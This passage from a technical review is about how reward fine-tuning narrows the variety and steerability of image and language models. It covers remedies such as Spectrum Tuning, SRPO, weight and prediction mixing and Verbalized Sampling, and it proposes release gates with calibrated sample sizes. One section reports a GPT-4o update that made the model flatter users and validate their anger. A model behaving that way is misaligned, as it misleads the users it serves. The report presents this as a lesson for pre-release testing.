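When the prompt contained only a description, fewer than 20% of the pretrained models' answers were valid, while the instruction-tuned models gave mostly valid answers but kept repeating them. Spectrum Tuning helped most with these description-only prompts. Its advantage over the pretrained models was much smaller when the prompt included examples.

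The last column matters most for repairing a finished model. Spectrum Tuning undid most of the narrowing even when it started from the instruction-tuned weights, so ordinary post-training had not permanently removed the variety. Dierking and colleagues' recognition repair gave a similar result for steerability. A developer would still need to check that the repaired model can hold a normal conversation.

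The choice of training data matters as well as its format. Sorensen and colleagues trained models on 3,900 sequences from their own collection, and these models produced 21.8 distinct valid answers from a description. Models trained on the same number of sequences in the same format, but from tasks with a single right answer, produced 12.7.

Spectrum-tuned models do worse than instruction-tuned ones on tests of general ability, scoring about as well as pretrained models. They also often fail to follow requests such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best answer and covering the full range of answers may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each. The main version of spectrum tuning skips preference optimization, so the results don't show how much control would survive a later preference stage.

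Reinforcement learning can also use conditioning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the model a "mode" token as an extra input, so that different tokens can produce different kinds of answers. This helps a user who wants variety, but a user who wants a particular style also needs to know which token produces it.

### Scoring one picture under two prompts

Developers of image generators can use conditions to change the reward. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), which scores each picture under two contrasting prompts and rewards the difference. For a picture of a pizza, one prompt might start with "Realistic photo" and the other with "CG Render".

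To see why this helps, split a reward model's score into a part that depends on the prompt and a general bias that doesn't:

$$r(x,p) = m(x,p) + b(x).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $p$ is the prompt, $m$ measures how well they match and $b$ is the bias, such as the liking for reddish tones that Shen and colleagues attribute to HPSv2. If $p_1$ describes the wanted quality and $p_2$ the unwanted one, then

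$$r(x,p_1) - r(x,p_2) = m(x,p_1) - m(x,p_2),$$

and the bias cancels. Suppose a glossy red picture gets a bonus of 0.5 for its color, a match of 0.2 with the realistic prompt and a match of 0.4 with the computer-graphics prompt. A plain photograph gets no bonus, and its matches are 0.4 and 0.2. Under the realistic prompt alone, the glossy picture wins by 0.7 to 0.4. With the difference as the reward, the photograph wins by 0.2 to −0.2.

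The bias cancels completely only if it is equally strong under both prompts. In the reward models that Shen and colleagues use, the score is a dot product between a list of numbers for the picture, $f(x)$, and one for the text, $C$. The difference between the two scores is $f(x) \cdot (C_1 - C_2)$, which removes whatever the two text lists share, including the pizza that both prompts mention. The reward therefore does little to make the generator follow the rest of the prompt better. Shen and colleagues also describe a variant, $(1-k)\,r(x,p_2) + k\,r(x,p_1)$, that keeps the shared part. It counts the bias once and the difference $k$ times, so a larger $k$ makes the bias less important without removing it.

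In the main version of SRPO, the cancellation is also only approximate, because the training code calculates the reward and the penalty on two reconstructions of a picture, at different noise levels. To make each one, the code adds known noise to the picture, lets the model remove a little of it and then uses the known noise to remove the rest. Using the same reconstruction for both gave slightly less realistic pictures.

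The table compares SRPO with other ways of tuning FLUX.1 [dev] on HPSv2.1. Direct-Align uses the same noise-and-recover training as SRPO but with an ordinary reward. DanceGRPO is a version of GRPO for image models. The first three columns give the share of pictures, across 500 prompts, that trained human raters called excellent.

| Version | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
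| Before tuning | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 0.678 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.585 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 0.668 |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 0.665 |

The gap between Direct-Align and SRPO suggests that the contrasting prompts produced nearly all of the improvement. Raters saw a large improvement, but the reward model HPSv2.1, used in the usual way, scored SRPO at 0.289, the same as before tuning. The score on GenEval, the earlier test of prompt-following, fell slightly, as one would expect if the shared part of the prompt cancels.

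Shen and colleagues also used other control words to train versions that made brighter or darker pictures, comics or concept art. The method worked best with words that were common in the reward model's training data, such as "painting". Training toward "cyberpunk", which was less common there, improved human ratings only a little and sometimes left grid-like marks on the pictures. For "Renaissance", the user still had to name the style in the prompt. Combining a rare word with a common one, as in "Renaissance-style" and "oil painting", helped.

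SRPO gives developers more control over the default, but it is weakest for the rare styles that reward fine-tuning is most likely to suppress. The developer has to choose the control words before training, and users can't change them later. Shen and colleagues tested whether training toward a style improved that style, but not whether a model trained toward realism could still make good cartoons.

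### Mixing weights after training

An older approach trains several models and postpones the choice between rewards. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Rame, Couairon and colleagues start with one model, tune a separate copy on each reward and average the copies' weights:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

A user who cares mostly about the first reward can choose a large $\lambda_1$. The mixed model is the same size as one copy and runs just as fast. Training a separate model for every balance between two rewards, in steps of 10%, would take 11 training runs instead of two.

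Averaging the weights of neural networks often ruins them, but it works here because the copies share a starting point and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues found that a mixture generally scored at least as well on each reward as the same weighted average of the copies' scores. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize text, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. On news and Reddit posts, the mixtures offered a range of trade-offs about as good as that from separate training runs. The researchers also successfully mixed four assistant models and five image-captioning models.

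The mixture can only favor qualities that someone has trained a copy for. An even mix is also meant to produce outputs that each do fairly well on both rewards, not equal numbers suited to one or the other. Mixing a model tuned for fashion photographs with one tuned for minimalist drawings could produce the kind of compromise Krea wanted to avoid.

The same arithmetic can scale post-training up or down. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tests this by adding $\alpha$ times the change in weights to the base model, then measuring the error on random choices with known probabilities. With Qwen2.5, the error was 0.198 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.459 at $\alpha = 1$ (the released model) and 0.519 at $\alpha = 1.25$. With OLMo 2's SFT stage, the errors at the same values of $\alpha$ were 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410. Scaling post-training down therefore restores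 variety, but it can also remove some of the instruction-following that the training added.

Restoring only part of the network may be a better compromise. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) returns a selected block of layers to their pretrained weights. In three model families, the resulting models gave more varied answers to open-ended questions than the post-trained models did, and most answers remained correct. Restoring the same number of the earliest or latest layers worked less well.

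### Preference as a guidance signal

Image models can also mix predictions instead of weights. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, run the base model and the tuned model at every sampling step and combine their predictions:

$$v = (1-w)\,v_{\text{base}} + w\,v_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Setting $w = 0$ gives the base model, $w = 1$ gives the tuned model, and values above 1 go further in the direction of tuning. Annealed Importance Guidance, from the previous section, uses the same kind of mixture but changes the weights during sampling and never goes past the tuned model.

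Mixing the predictions this way corresponds to multiplying powers of the two models' probabilities. If the tuned model has reached the exact solution for its reward $R$, then

$$p_{\text{base}}^{\,1-w}\; p_{\text{tuned}}^{\,w} \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}^{\,1-w}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,e^{R/\beta}\big)^{w} = p_{\text{base}}\,e^{wR/\beta}.$$

This is the solution for a KL weight of $\beta/w$. Users can therefore change the penalty's strength after training, whereas Jena and colleagues needed a separate run for each value of $\beta$. In the earlier 70/30 example, a model tuned at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the higher-scoring output 54% of the time. Setting $w$ to 0.5 lowers this to 41%, and setting it to 2 raises it to 76%.

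The derivation applies to the end of sampling, when the picture is almost clean. At noisier steps, the mixture only approximates the right prediction, and real training rarely reaches the exact solution. But in a simple test with points on a line, the samples closely followed the predicted distributions. Jin and colleagues report that settings above 1 also improved tuned image models on human preference, composition and spelling.

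#### Separate models of what people like and dislike

The preference signal doesn't have to come from a fully tuned model. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* proposes tuning one copy of the base model only on the preferred pictures in a preference dataset and another only on the rejected ones. Both copies use the ordinary denoising loss. At each sampling step, the sampler adds the difference between their predictions to the prediction of the unchanged base model:

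$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{liked}} - \epsilon_{\text{disliked}}).$$

This method is called contrastive preference-guided diffusion (cPGD). A simpler version, PGD, subtracts the base model's prediction from that of one lightly trained DPO model. Diffusion-NPO also trains a model of what people dislike, but uses it in place of the negative branch of ordinary guidance.

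The paper compared each method with plain SDXL on six automatic scores and two sets of prompts. On average, a published DPO version of SDXL won 65.2% of comparisons, Diffusion-NPO 54.1%, PGD 70.3% and cPGD 70.8%. Users could also choose the strength to get higher rewards than with Diffusion-DPO, and pictures that were more diverse and closer to natural ones. The two tuned copies can also guide other versions of SDXL. cPGD raised the win rate of a version already tuned with SPO from 76.9% to 82.2%.

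These are mostly preference scores, and the paper did not test requests for unattractive pictures or unusual styles. Still, the base model stays intact, so setting $w$ to 0 restores all of its behavior.

#### Turning preference up too far

Raising the guidance weight eventually makes pictures worse. In tests on SDXL with DPO models trained for different lengths of time, scores rose until the weight reached about 6, then fell. The pictures looked less natural as the weight increased, and very high weights made them chaotic. Models with less training deteriorated less, so the same weight may be mild for a lightly tuned model but extreme for a heavily tuned one.

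Stronger preference training has a similar drawback. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tuned several image models on ImageReward with KL weights equivalent to $\beta = 1$, 0.1 and 0.025. Stronger tuning corrected some malformed objects but also made the images noticeably brighter and whiter. By the formula above, setting $w = 40$ on the $\beta = 1$ model targets the same solution as tuning with $\beta = 0.025$.

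Part of the problem is that preference training also has to repair mistakes left by pretraining. Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore first trained the models with a reward for resembling real pictures, which needs no human preferences. After this step, preference training produced models that scored higher on HPSv2 for the same drift in brightness and color.

### Strength is not style

A strength setting doesn't specify which style or view the model should produce. In the earlier example, the base model complies with a request for a charcoal portrait 80% of the time. The table uses the exact solution to show how often the mixed model would comply at different strengths if the developer tuned the model at $\beta = 0.02$.

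| Strength $w$ | Reward ranks the drawing 0.1 higher | Reward ranks the photograph 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 25% |
| 1 (tuned model) | 99.8% | 3% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 0.02% |

If the reward ranks the photograph higher, turning the strength down helps, but compliance can't rise above the base model's 80%. If it ranks the drawing higher, the same change makes the model less reliable. The best setting depends on the request, and users may not know how the reward model would rank the outputs. A negative $w$ could in theory raise compliance in the second column, but it would also push the picture toward other qualities people dislike.

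To choose a style, users need an input that changes which outputs are likely. In Spectrum Tuning, the description and examples are that input. Rewarded soups can provide one if each reward represents a different taste. In the earlier example of three groups who like fashion photographs, minimalist drawings and watercolors, a developer could tune one copy of the model for each group and let users choose between them. But the preference data would have to record each annotator's group, which pooled comparisons don't do.

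### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a joke but a varied list when the user asks for a distribution. The user can then read the list or have a program pick from it.

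The experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, and used leading models of 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 100, for how much the answers differed in meaning. Every method produced the same total number of answers.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
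| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time, and human raters also judged them more varied. In a comparison of training stages, it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The gains were 1.5 to 2 times larger in bigger models. The basic version slightly lowered quality, mainly in smaller models, but quality rose in larger models when they reasoned before answering. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, and lower thresholds gave more unusual answers.

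Much of the benefit comes from asking for a list. By the table's figures, a plain list gave 59% of the basic version's gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage in also asking for probabilities. When models could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when simply asked for all of them and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

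Asking for everything in one reply also worked better in experiments with random choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one choice at a time, including warnings about its bias and step-by-step instructions. The average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of examples or for the probabilities reduced it to 0.03. GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of calls when told not to pick 42, its usual "random" number.

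Some uses need a separate answer from each simulated person. For these, the paper's method is to shuffle the answer options and reword the question on every call, which reduced the error on opinion polls by 21%. Asking for the whole distribution in one reply, as in the polling test described earlier, reduced the error more.

#### Does this contradict the Olmo 3 study?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Olmo 3's loss of diversity lies in its learned weights. The only change they tested at inference was skipping the model's reasoning, so their result may not rule out other remedies at inference. They also compared answers from separate replies to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt and compared answers that often came from the same reply, where the earlier answers were in the model's context and it could avoid repeating them.

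Both results can be true because training can leave a model with one dominant answer to "Tell me a joke" without removing its ability to list many jokes. Verbalized Sampling uses that ability but doesn't change the weights, so the narrow default returns when someone asks for one joke. Karouzos and colleagues recommend broadening the SFT data with more teachers and styles, which would address the default itself.

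Neither study tested steerability. A list of five poems may include a style the user wouldn't otherwise have seen, but a user who already wants a particular style needs the model to produce it on request.

### What each method costs

| Method | What someone can set | Extra training | Cost when generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning | Description and examples in the prompt | One pass over about 39,000 sequences | Longer prompts |
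| SRPO | Control words, before training | 5.3 GPU-hours on FLUX.1 [dev] | None |
| Rewarded soups | Weight of each reward | One run per reward | None once mixed |
| Reinforcement learning guidance, PGD | Strength | None beyond the tuned model | Two models, about twice the time |
| cPGD | Strength | Two short runs | Three models and three predictions per step |
| Verbalized Sampling | Number of answers, probability threshold | None | Several answers per reply |

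Guidance takes the most computation to run because every picture needs predictions from more than one model. Developers can avoid this by distilling the combined predictions into a single model, and a distilled version of cPGD still did better than the alternatives in the paper's tests. But if they distill at only one guidance strength, users can no longer adjust it.

Most of the effort in conditioning goes into the data. Sorensen and colleagues' Spectrum Tuning required sources whose outputs were already grouped by person or process. SRPO needs no new labels, but its reward model must already have learned what the control words mean.

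Verbalized Sampling takes little extra computation when someone wants many answers, since it produces them in fewer calls, but most of the generated text is wasted if they want only one. Verbalized Sampling is also the only method in the table that people can use on a closed model without the provider's help. Mixing predictions or weights requires access to the base model, which many companies don't release.

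## What should be tested before a tuned model is released?

Before releasing a tuned model, developers should check that it can still do on request what it could do before tuning. One way to enforce this is an evaluation gate, which allows release only if measured control has fallen by no more than a set amount from the checkpoint before tuning. Such gates are still mostly a proposal for steerability and variety. Some developers block releases over safety problems, but none appears to publish measurements of steerability or variety from before and after reward fine-tuning.

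If a model fails a gate, the developer still has to repair the loss by changing the reward, strengthening the penalty, returning to an earlier checkpoint or trying another remedy, and then test again. Small losses can also add up. With a limit of 5 points per stage, a model could lose 4 points at each of three stages and pass every gate, despite losing 12 in total. Developers therefore also need to compare the finished model with one fixed early checkpoint. In Olmo 3's Think line, a gate at the DPO stage alone would have detected little loss of variety, because SFT had already removed most of it.

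### A test panel

The table proposes one test for each kind of control. The developer runs every test on both checkpoints with the same prompts.

| What to test | Prompts | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual styles | Named styles from common to obscure, plus looks such as blur or gloom | Share of pictures that show the requested style |
| Leaving things out | The same scene with and without the exclusion | How much less often the named object appears |
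| Opposing views | Every question once for each side | Share of questions on which the model follows both requests |
| Calibration | Questions with known answers | ECE, plus the Brier score or AUROC |
| Variety | One prompt, 16 or more samples | Average difference between samples, overall and among the acceptable ones |

The test for exclusion should include prompts that contain the negation and prompts that put it in a separate negative prompt, because training can affect the two differently. The test for opposing views should include both multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers, since Dierking and colleagues found that models that failed almost every multiple-choice question could still argue for the requested side in their own words.

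A test should give rare requests enough weight to affect its result. Chang and colleagues point out that tests built from real conversations contain many requests to make a text "more formal and longer" but few to make one "more formal but shorter", so they sample goals evenly to make both kinds count.

Answer length can distort a measure of variety based on how predictable a model's answers are, because text gets easier to predict as an answer goes on. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses such a measure to compare four training stages of OLMo 2, and first cuts all answers to a prompt to the same length.

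### Averages can hide lost requests

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, ran the kind of paired test needed before release. For each of 553 GenEval prompts not used in training, they generated 32 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 32 with the version tuned on GenEval with Flow-GRPO. Both models started from the same noise.

Tuning raised average success from 51% to 91% under a strict scoring rule. The original model failed all 32 attempts on 47 prompts. The tuned model solved 43 of those at least once, so tuning made more requests achievable. Only one prompt's success rate fell by more than 10 points.

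A second version, trained without a KL penalty, had a slightly higher average success rate of 92%, but its success rate fell by more than 10 points on ten prompts. For "a white sandwich", success fell from 28% to 3%, while the version with the penalty reached 84%. A release check based only on the average would have favored the model that got worse on more prompts. A better check would also count the prompts that got worse and retest them, because with 32 pictures per prompt, some drops of 10 points are due to chance.

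Variety fell by a third in the version with the penalty, from 0.36 to 0.24 on 200 of the prompts. Zhang and Liu note that part of this fall comes from fewer mistakes, so the panel also measures variety among acceptable samples.

### Why the judge should not be the training reward

A reward model is a poor test of a generator trained on it, because training pushes the generator toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. As described earlier, several image reward models also score conventional pictures above unusual ones when the prompt asks for something unusual.

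Zhang and Liu warn about the consequences of judging pictures with the same object detector that supplied the training reward, as they did. The original model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and marked wrong. After tuning without a penalty, the model drew a purple animal and passed every time. But all its pictures now had the same pale background, and different starting noises gave nearly identical compositions. The score didn't reflect this loss of variety because the detector checks objects, colors and positions.

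OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users, and the measures it uses in such trials include the same ratings. The trial and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

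OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Pre-release testing therefore has to cover the final combined model.

A separate judge can still be unreliable, so developers need to check it against human judgments. *NegT2IBench* collected human labels for 600 pictures, many from prompts that said what a picture should not show. Its own scorer, which uses object detection and geometry, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the human scores. Six standard image-text and reward scores reached at most 0.28. Language models that can read images did better than those six, but most agreed with people much less when the question contained a negation. Asking "is the bench wooden?" and expecting "no" is therefore safer than asking "is the bench non-wooden?"

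### Two new benchmarks for leaving things out

NegT2IBench has 4,800 prompts that combine up to two properties the picture must show with up to two it must not show. These properties are color, material and four kinds of relation between objects, such as which is in front. Every named object has to appear, so a model can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Eleven image models each made four pictures per prompt, for a total of 211,200.

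Nine of the eleven models did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one, by 23 points on average. Accuracy across all models fell from 85.0% to 31.3% for color but barely changed for distance between objects (45.8% to 43.2%). When a picture failed a statement, the most common reason (41.5% of cases) was that it showed what the prompt had ruled out. The best model satisfied everything in the prompt in only 31.4% of its pictures.

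Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, built a much larger benchmark called T2I-NSI. It contains 759,869 pairs of prompts, such as "an ambulance is on the road" and "there is not an ambulance on the road". They generated pictures for about 152,000 pairs with each of three open models and for up to 1,200 pairs with each of three closed ones. The main score subtracts how strongly the unwanted thing appears under the negated prompt from how strongly it appears under the positive one:

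$$\text{NSI} = R^{+} - R^{-}.$$

A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored negation would score about 0. The open models scored 0.038 (FLUX.2), 0.031 (Qwen-Image) and 0.020 (Stable Diffusion 3.5). Two of the closed models, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scored about 0.09. Midjourney v7, which the researchers tested on only 228 pairs, did no better than the open models. The usual failure was to show the thing whether or not the prompt excluded it. Almost no model showed it only when the prompt excluded it.

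These scores partly reflect weak measuring tools. CLIP, one of the three models that score the pictures, hardly responded to the negation. People judged that the model had followed the negation in 6.2% of a representative sample of pairs, compared with 0.5% according to the automatic labels. The basic finding still holds, because people saw the unwanted thing in 87% of the pictures made from negated prompts.

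#### What they can tell us about reward tuning

Neither benchmark shows whether reward fine-tuning makes negation worse, because neither compares the same model before and after tuning. The top model on NegT2IBench, BLIP3-o NEXT, is an SFT version, but it differs from the others in design and data as well as in tuning. NegT2IBench includes Z-Image-Turbo but not the undistilled Z-Image, and even comparing those two would not separate the effects of reward tuning from those of distillation. Both benchmarks put the negation inside the prompt, so separate negative prompts need their own test.

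Developers could still use the prompts and scorers on their own checkpoints. NegT2IBench's scorer takes 0.78 seconds per picture on one GPU, or about four hours for the 19,200 pictures from one checkpoint. Developers should compare checkpoints by their accuracy on negated prompts and ignore the gap between positive and negated prompts, which can mislead. FLUX.2-klein's accuracy fell 43.8 points when a single statement became negative and Janus-Pro's fell 0.4, partly because FLUX.2-klein started much higher. If tuning raised a model's accuracy on positive prompts and left its accuracy on negated prompts unchanged, the gap would grow even though the model had got no worse at either.

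A picture can also pass by chance. A model asked for "a non-red cup" may draw a white one without having processed the "non". The researchers suggest a control prompt that asks only for a cup, to measure how often the model draws a red one when no color is specified.

### Calibration as a release criterion

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that every main test score should come with a calibration score. If two models are both right 90% of the time but only one gives its wrong answers low confidence, that model is more useful. The paper adds that poor calibration also damages research, because developers use models' confidence to judge other models' answers and to select training data.

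Adding a calibration score to most existing tests would take little extra work. The score requires only the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right, and tests of mathematics, code and multiple-choice knowledge already mark answers right or wrong. Open-ended writing is harder because many different answers can be good. The paper proposes that leaderboards add a calibration column and that reviewers treat a missing score as a flaw in the method.

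These are proposals for reporting, but a developer who computes expected calibration error (ECE) before and after tuning could also use it to decide whether to release the model. The developer should fix the number of confidence groups in advance, because ECE depends on it. Users of chat products usually see only text, so the developer should test the confidence the model states in its answers as well as its internal probabilities.

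### How many prompts does a gate need?

Suppose a model follows 80% of unusual requests before tuning and 75% after. The number of independent prompts per model needed to detect this fall with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting it) at the 5% significance level is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25\big)}{(0.80 - 0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

With 300 prompts per model, the test would detect the fall only about 31% of the time. If the gate blocked a release only when the test found a significant fall, a developer could pass more easily by testing fewer prompts.

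Testing both models on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, because some requests are hard for both models and the comparison no longer depends on which model happened to get them. Only prompts on which the two models differ then matter. If only the old model succeeds on a share $b$ of prompts and only the new one on a share $c$, the bracket in the formula becomes $b + c - (b-c)^2$. About 460 prompts are enough when $b$ is 10% and $c$ is 5%, and about 275 when they are 7% and 2%. If the two models' successes are unrelated, using the same prompts doesn't help and the test still needs 1,090. Extra samples from one prompt make that prompt's result more precise, but they can't replace new prompts because they don't test other requests.

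A stricter rule is to release the model only if the 95% confidence interval for the fall stays below the limit. With a limit of 5 points and 300 separate prompts per model, the interval would extend about 6.4 points to either side, so even a model with no measured fall would fail. With 1,090 prompts per model, it would extend about 3.4 points, and a model that truly hadn't changed would pass 83% of the time. If all five tests in the panel had this pass rate and were independent, that model would pass all of them only about 40% of the time. Testing both models on the same prompts would raise that to about 95% if their results differed on 15% of prompts.

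### Objections to gates

If developers train on a gate's prompts, or on close copies, a pass is weak evidence of how the model will handle other requests. Repeated testing also makes a pass less informative, though to a lesser degree. Under the stricter rule, a model with a true fall of 5 points has a 2.5% chance of passing. If a developer tests ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%, assuming independent errors. Developers can reduce both risks by keeping a fresh set of prompts for the final decision.

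Developers can also disclose how their tests relate to training. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to training. It added that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Choosing the limits also involves value judgments. If one request in a thousand is for a Dada collage, a model could lose that style completely and its average success rate, weighted by use, would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Weighting every style equally would protect the collage but might block a model that most users prefer. Developers can't use statistics to choose between these weightings or to decide which political views belong in the test, but they can at least publish the weights and limits before seeing the results.

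Some losses are intended, such as a new refusal to make disallowed pictures. The developer can list these in advance and test them separately, to avoid counting a safety improvement as a failure or mistaking an accidental loss for a safety measure. A release test could also block a model whose gains outweigh its losses. Zhang and Liu's tuned model would fail a 10% limit on lost variety, even though it follows far more requests. In such cases, a developer could release the tuned model and keep the earlier one available, as Alibaba did with Z-Image and its Turbo version.

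### What developers publish now

The parts of this proposal exist separately. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to treating issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation that could block GPT-6 Astra from internal use. That evaluation tests for misaligned behavior, so a model could pass it even after losing many legitimate styles and views.

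Anthropic has reported a test of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, and a June 2026 system card has a section on the subject. The test gives a model requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and checks whether the responses differ. It compares finished models, so it can't show what preference training changed. Even-handedness is also different from steerability, since a model that argued both sides equally badly would still be even-handed.

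Reporting on calibration has gotten worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. The paper presents this as an illustration and says it may have missed isolated cases. It names one earlier exception, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plots calibration before and after post-training.

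For variety, the developers of *Z-Image* come closest with the diversity labels described earlier, but they give no numbers. Most before-and-after measurements come from outside researchers. Karouzos and colleagues could measure how variety changed during Olmo 3's training because its developers had released the intermediate checkpoints, but for closed models only the developer can make that comparison.
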